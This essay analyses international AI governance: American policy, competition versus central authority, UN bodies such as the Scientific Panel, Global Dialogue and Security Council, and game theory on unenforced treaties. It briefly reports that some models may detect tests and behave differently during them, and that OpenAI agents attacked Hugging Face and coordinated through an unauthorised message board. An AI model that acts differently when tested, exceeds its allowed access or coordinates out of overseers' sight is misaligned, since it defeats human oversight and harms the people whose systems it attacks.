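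### American words and American conduct

The administration cooperates more than its speeches suggest. It endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration despite Kratsios's speech there, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. In June 2026 it joined the other G7 governments in pledging to coordinate more closely on the risks of advanced AI. It has even made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

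The United States also wants some global standards. According to CSIS, its July 2025 executive order on AI exports aims at worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models, although Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States preferred to work with local technology "rather than imposing global standards". A country that runs its public services on American systems will also adopt many American rules without having had a vote on them.

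The most charitable reading is that the administration accepts cooperation that is voluntary, narrow or led by Washington, and rejects bodies that could outvote it. Many powerful states have behaved this way, and the position is coherent. But it is a policy about American freedom of action, not a principle that all governance should be local. It also leaves a great deal of power in one place. In September Trump wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, Roytburg reported.

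In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's. The White House does seem isolated on safety rules, but 35 governments have signed the statement on AI opportunity. Australia and Singapore helped to launch Pax Silica and later signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models. They apparently see no contradiction between buying American systems and wanting international rules for them.

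### Competition as a check

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States. It had not let a single new company into the market for major routes since its creation in 1938.

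The investor Marc Andreessen applied this reasoning to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He warned that some company leaders who call for regulation want a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and free software. He wanted governments to let large and small companies build AI freely, so that none could dominate. Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups, so he has an interest too.

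Capture would probably be worse in an international body. In 1978, forty years after creating the airline board, Congress passed a law ending its control over routes. Many governments would have to agree to repair a captured treaty body, and any that benefited from the capture could refuse. A company that disliked the body's rules would also have no other jurisdiction to move to.

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards, as Stigler's theory of regulatory capture would predict. But they also asked governments to ensure that no one company or country held the power of AI. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears about AI overblown. All three may be sincere, but their positions also suit their commercial interests, so lobbying alone is poor evidence of capture, and the content of the rules is better evidence.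 The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with the largest risks, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Such a threshold burdens the biggest developers and spares most newcomers.

Supporters of competition put particular hope in open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable chips can run and alter the models. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, defended this practice in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that people who hold the weights can adapt a model to almost anything, including uses that a company would not allow through its own service. In his view, a law that let only licensed companies and governments hold the weights of very powerful models would give them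 enormous power over everyone else.

This is a good argument, because an open model gives customers an alternative, which weakens domination in Pettit's sense. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a related case to the Security Council in 2025. She called for smaller systems that learn from far less data, because the dominance of a few companies "narrows both our science and who gets to shape it". Rivalry between states can also help, because a government that rival states are courting can bargain with them. In September 2026 China's ambassador urged countries to promote open-source models and resist "digital hegemony", and Kratsios offers open models too.

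Open models are a limited check on power. A hospital still needs chips to run one, and the developer may not publish the next one. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so a general plotting a coup could remove the respect for law that O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in.

Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) makes the most developed historical argument for rivalry between states. Scheidel argues that no empire ruled most of Europe again after Rome fell, and that this lasting division made modern growth and freedom possible. A ruler who persecuted thinkers or merchants could lose them to a neighbour. For instance, the philosopher John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683. A single world regulator would leave a dissident or an unpopular inventor nowhere to go.

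The same rival states fought one another for centuries and conquered much of the world. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, reminded the Security Council in 2025 that new technology had helped Europeans to enslave Africans, and that gunpowder had "decimated" them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He asked for global governance to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". Competition among Europeans did very little to protect Africans, and competition between the United States and China may protect Sierra Leone no better.

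### Whether competition would last

Competition can also end with one winner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. When models improve slowly, its customers may hardly notice. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, and do several years' worth in six months, the same six-month lead could let the company take control of everyone else's computers.

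Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is sympathetic to decentralisation but shares this worry. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he considered the proposal that many competing AI systems should keep one another in check. He doubted that such a balance would be stable, because he had seen how hard Ethereum's developers worked to stop any one program or group from dominating their network.

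Rivals copy one another, hire one another's staff and sometimes steal one another's secrets, all of which shortens leads. But the five largest owners of AI compute have been increasing their combined share, which weakens the case for relying on competition. Competition also needs some law to survive. If the two leading laboratories wanted to merge, only a regulator could stop them, though a national regulator might be enough.

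The competition argument would weaken most if the best open model fell further behind the best model overall, or if a leading company stopped selling its strongest model and kept it for its own use. Customers could not then switch away from that model, and rivals could not learn from it. The argument would be much stronger than it is now if several companies and open models stayed close in capability even after AI took over most AI research.

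### The danger of a central authority

Kratsios's remark about tyranny has a long history in philosophy. Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape violence only by submitting to a ruler strong enough to overawe them all. Locke replied in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody would be foolish enough to guard against "polecats or foxes" and then think it safe to be "devoured by lions". Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

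1. To protect the world from dangerous AI, an authority must be able to stop every company and every government from building it.
2. If the authority can stop every government, no government can stop the authority.
3. The people who run it will be no better than other people, and such a position will attract some who want to misuse it.
4. If they do misuse it, nobody will be left outside to resist them or to take in those who flee.
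5. So the authority could be more dangerous than the AI systems it was meant to stop.

The economist Bryan Caplan defends the fourth step in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argues that totalitarian governments have had trouble lasting partly because their leaders and subjects could see richer and freer countries abroad. Under a totalitarian world government, no such countries would exist. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of one arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. AI adds to this worry because such a government, like the plotters of an AI-enabled coup, would need few human staff.

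How much surveillance global governance of AI would require depends on how much computing power it takes to build dangerous systems. As long as training a frontier model takes large data centres, an authority could monitor only those. If better methods let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, it would have to watch almost everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some technology let small groups easily destroy civilisation, only extremely effective policing and global governance could prevent it. He recognised that such powers could serve a tyrant, but thought they might still be the lesser danger.

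The second step holds only if one body has every power it needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but it commands no troops and has to leave punishment to governments. An AI agency designed this way could hardly rule the world, but it could hardly stop the United States or China either. Giving it more power to protect people would also make it more dangerous, although safeguards such as divided powers might ease this trade-off. Immanuel Kant took a similar view of world politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He feared that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", but wanted free states to join a federation under law.

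Opponents can reply that weak bodies gain power over time, as Kratsios warned. The European Union's history partly supports this argument. The EU grew out of a coal and steel community that six countries agreed to in 1951, and its laws now cover AI. But governments had to consent to each new treaty, and the United Kingdom could leave in 2020. The UN's history is evidence against the argument. Article 43 of its 1945 Charter provides for states to make armed forces available to the Security Council by special agreement, but no state has ever made one.

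The argument also depends on what would happen without such an authority. If one company or country won the AI race outright, it would have the same unchecked power, with no charter and no other states on its board. People who fear a central authority therefore have to hope that competition lasts, and the evidence that it will is mixed.

Critics' fear that a global AI inspectorate would exceed its limits would be less persuasive if dangerous AI remained expensive to build, or if other inspectorates with strong powers had stayed within theirs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is an encouraging example. Its inspectors can enter military and industrial sites, and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile declared by its members. The organisation did not use this access to gain power over them. But most armies had little use for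 chemical weapons by then, whereas an AI inspectorate's own officials, or the governments behind them, might badly want to use the AI it was guarding.

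## What the United Nations can and cannot do

If an American company's AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the Barbadian government could take the matter to the United Nations. In the General Assembly, Barbados would have the same vote as the United States or China, but the Assembly's resolutions could not oblige either of them to do anything. The Security Council can oblige every state to act, but it has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can block its decisions. Supporters of dialogue among all states want rules that every state helps write and has to follow, but neither body offers both.

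### From the advisory body to resolution 79/325

The UN's present work on AI began in October 2023, when Guterres convened the advisory body that later found that 118 countries were part of none of seven major AI initiatives. The body finished its work in September 2024, the same month that member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The compact included two of the body's recommendations, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Another, a global fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, was still only a proposal in July 2026.

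Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how the two new bodies would work. On 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact, the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote. The United States let the resolution pass, although the UN's account of the session shows that it demanded a vote the same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text.

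The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both the expert Panel and the yearly Dialogue to "the non-military domain". A June draft (UN, 2025) attached that phrase to the Compact's commitments, but the final wording applies it to everything the two bodies do. A general's use of AI soldiers to seize power would therefore fall largely outside their remit. The Assembly addressed military AI in a separate resolution in December 2024.

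The Assembly also gave the two bodies no budget. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources and mandates", and donors may add voluntary contributions as long as these are public. The UN's regular budget for all its work in 2026 is about $3.45 billion, an amount companies now spend on AI in a little over a day.

### Choosing the Scientific Panel

An open call for experts ran for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported, and Guterres recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. Under the resolution, no more than two could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. Two of the 40 are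 American and two are Chinese. The members elected two co-chairs in March 2026: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The United States had turned against the project by the time the list reached the Assembly in February 2026. Its representative demanded a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's record of the meeting, the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. The other 72 member states did not vote.

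The United States also complained that the selection was not transparent. This complaint has some merit, since UN officials picked about one applicant in 65 and governments then voted on the list as a whole. The charge of overreach is weaker, because the Panel cannot make rules or even recommend policies. The vote illustrates the Assembly's power in general, since the United States could not stop the Panel from starting work, but the Panel's reports cannot force it to change its policies.

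### What the Panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) delivered a preliminary report in July 2026, after three months, one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel discussed concentrated power at length. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91% of all these models, so many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". The Panel warned that concentration on this scale "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

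The Panel also said that outsiders can check very little. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may detect tests and perform differently during them. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model at all. The Panel describes the result as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but waiting for it may mean they decide too late.

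The Panel listed the rules and codes that companies, governments and international bodies have adopted for AI, and concluded that evidence of their effectiveness in practice "remains thin". That conclusion covers the UN's own efforts, and it should lower confidence that new declarations amount to progress.

The Panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. Its count of notable models, for example, comes from Stanford HAI. It has no right to inspect laboratories or demand companies' records. Every government now receives the same assessment at the same time, which helps those that could never have produced one. But the Panel acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places, and it can't tell Barbados much about AI in small Caribbean banks if nobody has studied it.

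Short thematic briefs partly make up for the slow pace of an annual report. In September 2026 the Panel published one on the OpenAI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a quick response for the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Panel has also considered briefs on child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work. The UN (2026) expects the Panel's first full report in 2027.

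Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This process is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes the conclusions hard for governments to disown later. The AI Panel's findings do not need approval from the UN or its members, so the panel can work faster and write more freely. However, governments can more easily disown findings they dislike because they never agreed to them.

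The Panel's funding is another weakness. The Panel thanks its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group that eBay's founder set up, and says it could not have done its work without them. Its report names 21 people in the secretariat, nine from the UN's digital office and 12 from elsewhere in the UN system. Nothing suggests that the donors influenced the findings, and the members have promised to take no instructions from anyone. But the Panel could be in difficulty if these donors did not give again.

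### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share experience, and the UN describes it as "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first meeting in July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers. On either count, more than four fifths of the world's governments sent representatives.

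The organisers grouped the seven topics in the resolution into four themes:

1. AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
2. Gaps between countries in skills, infrastructure and access
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and whether national rules can work together
4. Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The timetable left little time for discussion. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for their opening session. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 44 seconds. The sessions on the first two themes ran at the same time, so a country that sent one official had to miss one.

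Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns read the national statements to see what the participants had in common, on the principle that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". Human rights were not common to all the statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, and the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights in theirs.

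A missing phrase in a short speech is weak evidence of what a government believes. Japan has signed the Framework Convention, and Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, raised human rights in its own statement. The omission is better evidence of what large blocs can agree to say together. A group with more than 130 members tends to leave out whatever divides them, and a rule against governments watching their own citizens would be divisive for many of them.

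The most common theme was access to AI technology and the ability to govern its use. EJIL: Talk! suggests that this is where the Dialogue could deliver commitments, since it fits the UN's long-standing work on development. That is probably right, but the theme is awkward for people worried about concentrated power. The Panel points out that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access while losing practical control over standards and safeguards. The American offer to sell partners a full package of AI systems would meet much of the demand for access without creating any common rules.

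### What the first Dialogue produced

The meeting's formal result was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September 2026, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion, and no government signed it or took on any duty under it.

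The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas where the co-chairs found views converging. First, AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit. Third, everyone who builds or uses AI must consider human rights, especially the protection of children. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet.

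The third point is hard to reconcile with the omission of human rights from several statements. The most likely explanation is that it won support largely because it mentions children, and hardly any government will oppose protecting them. Agreement on protecting children could still lead to something useful, such as a common approach to AI-generated sexual images of children. But it would be weak evidence that the same governments would accept limits on AI surveillance, and they could endorse all four points without changing anything they do.

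### What happens in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly gave its co-chairs a harder task than their predecessors had. They must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea became co-chairs in October 2026. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The previous co-chairs had noted that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

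The resolution does not define "common understanding" or specify what happens if governments fail to reach one. A definition of an AI incident, with a standard form for reporting it, would be a fairly ambitious but realistic outcome. If AI agents broke into banks in Barbados and Australia, officials in both countries could then describe the attacks in the same terms and see whether the same model was responsible. A paragraph welcoming AI's potential and noting its risks would add nothing to the summary from Geneva.

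The Assembly may use the September review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The review falls within the year that Guterres has given states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks. He leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade states to agree.

### The Security Council's powers

The Security Council is the only UN body that could force a state to restrain an AI company. The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise the use of force. Such a decision needs at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so the Council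 can discuss AI even when a permanent member objects.

In principle, the Security Council could declare an uncontrollable AI system a threat to peace, order all states to stop companies from training similar ones, and send inspectors to check. It has taken similar steps before. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it set up a commission to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes. In April 2004, in resolution 1540, it ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

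Neither precedent helps much against the strongest states. Iraq had just lost a war, and resolution 1540 required nothing that the five permanent members opposed. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and either government could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Council could probably stop a dangerous project in a small country without a powerful ally, but its authority is weakest over the countries with the most computing power. If it did write rules for AI, the five permanent members could impose them on the other 188 member states while blocking any attempt to enforce them against themselves.

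### The September 2026 meeting on frontier AI

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, convened by the United Kingdom, and its second in December 2024, convened by the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's 15 members issued a joint statement that recognised AI's risks to peace. The Stimson Center notes that they avoided taking a position on how to govern AI because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

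France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems and the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs to the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that executives of three leading AI companies (Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face) briefed the members amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself.

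Bengio, who asked for the most, wanted frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also named concentration of power as one of three major threats that need international cooperation, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). He and Altman both called for a common way to report AI incidents. Altman also called for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and other vital systems could warn one another about new weaknesses. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

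The UN could do some of these things without new powers. The Dialogue could agree on an incident report. The Council could require every state to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons, much as it did with resolution 1540. All five permanent members have already joined the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it. But no UN body can license a laboratory, so licensing would require willing national governments, including the two that matter most.

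The meeting was a briefing, a format in which the Security Council listens to speakers. The United States holds that talks must not become a step towards global governance, so a binding resolution on frontier models is very unlikely for now. Even without a vote, the meeting had some value, because the leaders of two frontier laboratories said publicly that their technology could escape human control, and national governments can hold the companies to that statement.

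### The ITU and UNESCO

Two of the UN's specialised agencies already write standards relevant to AI. One is the ITU, which governments founded in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks and which now sets technical standards for communications. Companies and universities can join it alongside its 194 member states. Its standards are mostly voluntary, but manufacturers follow them so that their products work together. For example, a phone can play a compressed video only if it supports the video's format.

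That incentive is much weaker for safety standards. A model whose developer ignores a standard for testing dangerous abilities will still run, and may reach the market sooner. The ITU is therefore best suited to problems such as labelling AI-generated images, where software from many companies has to recognise the same label. Firms that can send the most engineers to the ITU can also shape its standards, as Washington complains Chinese companies have done with facial recognition.

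The ITU was bringing countries together over AI before the Global Dialogue existed. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports that participants from around 170 countries attended the ITU's own meeting in July 2025. The Global Dialogue in Geneva a year later also drew wide attendance, but it was new in having a mandate from the General Assembly, with the task of agreeing on something by 2027.

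UNESCO oversees the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and helps governments assess how ready they are to apply it. An official in a small ministry can use that assessment to find out which laws and skills the country lacks. But UNESCO cannot penalise a government that ignores the Recommendation. It is also about to lose funding, because the United States, which provides roughly 8% of its budget, announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026.

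### Mandate, money and staff

No UN body can inspect AI data centres the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. The UN also has no dedicated fund for sharing AI's benefits, although the General Assembly encourages UN agencies to help poorer countries within their existing budgets.

| Function | UN body with a mandate | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Scientific Panel, for non-military AI only | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | 40 experts and a secretariat of about 20, more than half from other parts of the UN |
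| Convening | Global Dialogue, for up to two days a year and non-military AI only; Security Council, where AI affects peace | Existing UN resources; voluntary gifts for the Dialogue | A small joint secretariat for the Dialogue; regular UN staff for the Council |
| Setting standards | ITU for technical standards and UNESCO for ethics, mostly voluntary | The agencies' own budgets, with UNESCO about to lose American funding | Permanent staff, most of whom work on other subjects |
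| Inspecting | None for AI, though the Security Council could create an inspectorate | None | None |
| Enforcing | Security Council, if it finds a threat to peace and no permanent member uses its veto | None set aside for AI | None for AI; member states would have to apply sanctions or supply forces |
| Sharing benefits | UN development and specialised agencies, within their existing mandates | Existing budgets; the global fund is only a proposal | The agencies' existing staff |

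## Whether talks and promises change behaviour without enforcement

No UN body can compel the United States or China to restrain an AI company, and most other agreements on AI carry no penalties either. Supporters of dialogue among all states are therefore relying on unenforced promises to change what developers do. Hobbes thought such promises worthless, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Whether a developer keeps its promise depends largely on how much it would gain by breaking it.

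### Two developers who can slow down or race

Suppose two developers are each about to train a more powerful model. Each must choose whether to race ahead or slow down to make its model safer, before seeing what the other does. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because a badly tested model could harm them both. A developer that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses its customers to a rival that is no safer. A developer that races alone might get 3 or 5.

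| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the other slows | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone yields 3, each developer does best by matching the other. Let p be the probability one developer assigns to the other slowing. Slowing then yields 4p on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Slowing is better when p is above 2/3. Two developers that would both rather slow together will therefore race if each is only 60% sure the other will slow. Talks that raise this to 70% will lead both to slow, even with no penalty for racing.

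Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. In 1990 Robert Aumann pointed out that promises in such games are weak evidence of what a player will do. A developer that secretly plans to race still wants its rival to slow down, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. Honest and dishonest developers would make the same promise, so hearing it should not change p much.

In laboratory experiments, people seem to trust one another more than this reasoning allows. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported in 1992 that people who shared a limited resource overused it less once they could talk, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. Groups that could talk and also chose to fine one another did better still. But the experiments involved small sums, while an AI developer might stand to gain control of an industry.

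If racing alone yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival slows (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both slowed. Talks that only build trust will fail, because even a developer certain that its rival would slow does better by racing.

A penalty for racing can change this. If the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, is above 1, a developer whose rival slows does better by slowing too, so mutual slowing becomes stable. Mutual racing also remains stable until the expected penalty exceeds 2, above which slowing is best whatever the rival does. An authority that caught half of all violations would need a fine above 2 to make mutual slowing stable and above 4 to make slowing always best. If it caught one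 in ten, it would need fines above 10 and 20 respectively.

Between those two levels, talks become useful again. With an expected penalty of 1.5, each developer should slow if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow too. A penalty too weak to stop racing by itself may therefore be enough if the developers also talk.

The threat of retaliation can sometimes deter racing without a fine. Suppose two developers repeatedly choose whether to slow down or race, and each slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that races in the first round gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in each later one. On average, it loses more than it gains if the chance of another round after each one is above 1/3. But each developer must be able to see what the other did, and a developer that expects to gain a decisive lead may not care about later rounds.

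In practice nobody knows whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5, and the heads of two companies may disagree about it. Talks can therefore also work by changing what developers believe about that payoff. If good evidence convinces them that they could lose control of a model built in a hurry, racing alone will look less attractive, perhaps by enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

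### How treaties have performed

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health, law and political science at York University in Canada, led a ten-year study of whether treaties work, published in 2022. He explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured treaties' effects. The team pooled the results of the 82 better studies. One of the researchers answered "Not really" when the magazine Nautilus asked whether treaties work.

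*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an association with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

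The study compared four ways of holding states to treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This is a bad sign for the Framework Convention on AI, which has no penalties. However, governments may accept penalties mainly for promises they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would look more effective than it is.

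"No measurable benefit" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. A treaty that has few members, or that few people have studied, could do real good and still have no measurable benefit by this test. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough.

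Researchers found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour through social pressure, more than the law does later. If so, the Framework Convention may already have had much of its effect, although it is not yet in force. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the talks would explain less of the change.

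Whether a treaty changes behaviour without enforcement also depends on its subject. If one state breaks an agreement not to race, its rival can race too, and fear of this may keep both to the agreement. That threat does not work for human rights, as *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains, because a government cannot correct another's abuses by abusing its own citizens. A promise not to use AI to watch dissidents would therefore need other pressure, such as from voters, courts or campaigners.

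### The ozone treaty and the Cold War summits

The Montreal Protocol is a notable exception to the general failure of environmental treaties, according to the Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30*. Its members have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

Governments first promised, in the Vienna Convention of March 1985, to cooperate on ozone research and exchange information, but they set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiators already had a forum in which to respond, and in September 1987 they agreed on the first binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

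The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, its ban on trade with non-members changed the payoffs. In the game's terms, the ban cut the reward for racing alone from 5 to about 3. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell substitutes. The leading AI companies have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

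Publicity has also helped secure compliance with the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell back without any country having to impose trade sanctions. But scientists could measure the gas in the air from far away, and an AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

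Supporters of talks between rivals often point to the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, argues that the meeting mattered, although it produced no grand agreement, because it showed that rivals can talk before their rivalry subsides. The two leaders did agree that nobody could win a nuclear war. In December 1987 they signed a treaty under which their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors verify the destruction.

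The summit may well have made that treaty easier to reach, but Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and would have had reason to seek a deal anyway. Other summits went badly. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall ten weeks later, and the Cuban missile crisis followed the next year. The Cold War shows that talks can prepare an agreement between enemies, but it is a poor guide to how often they do.

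### What AI companies did with their promises

Treaties mostly bind states, and companies may respond differently. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of research on workplace safety, reports larger effects where inspectors imposed penalties than where they only visited or gave advice. The one randomised trial, which tested visits without penalties, found no effect. Factories differ greatly from AI laboratories, but their managers have a similar reason to put off expensive precautions.

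The best evidence on AI companies concerns the eight promises they made to the White House from July 2023, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

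The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple signed a year after the first group. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so this is a serious gap if the scores reflect what the companies do and not only what they disclose.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores are too generous. Eight companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, although they made no audio or image models.

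Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing non-public information with the government. This roughly fits the game's prediction that companies keep the promises that burden them least, but the pattern would look much the same if the promises had changed nothing.

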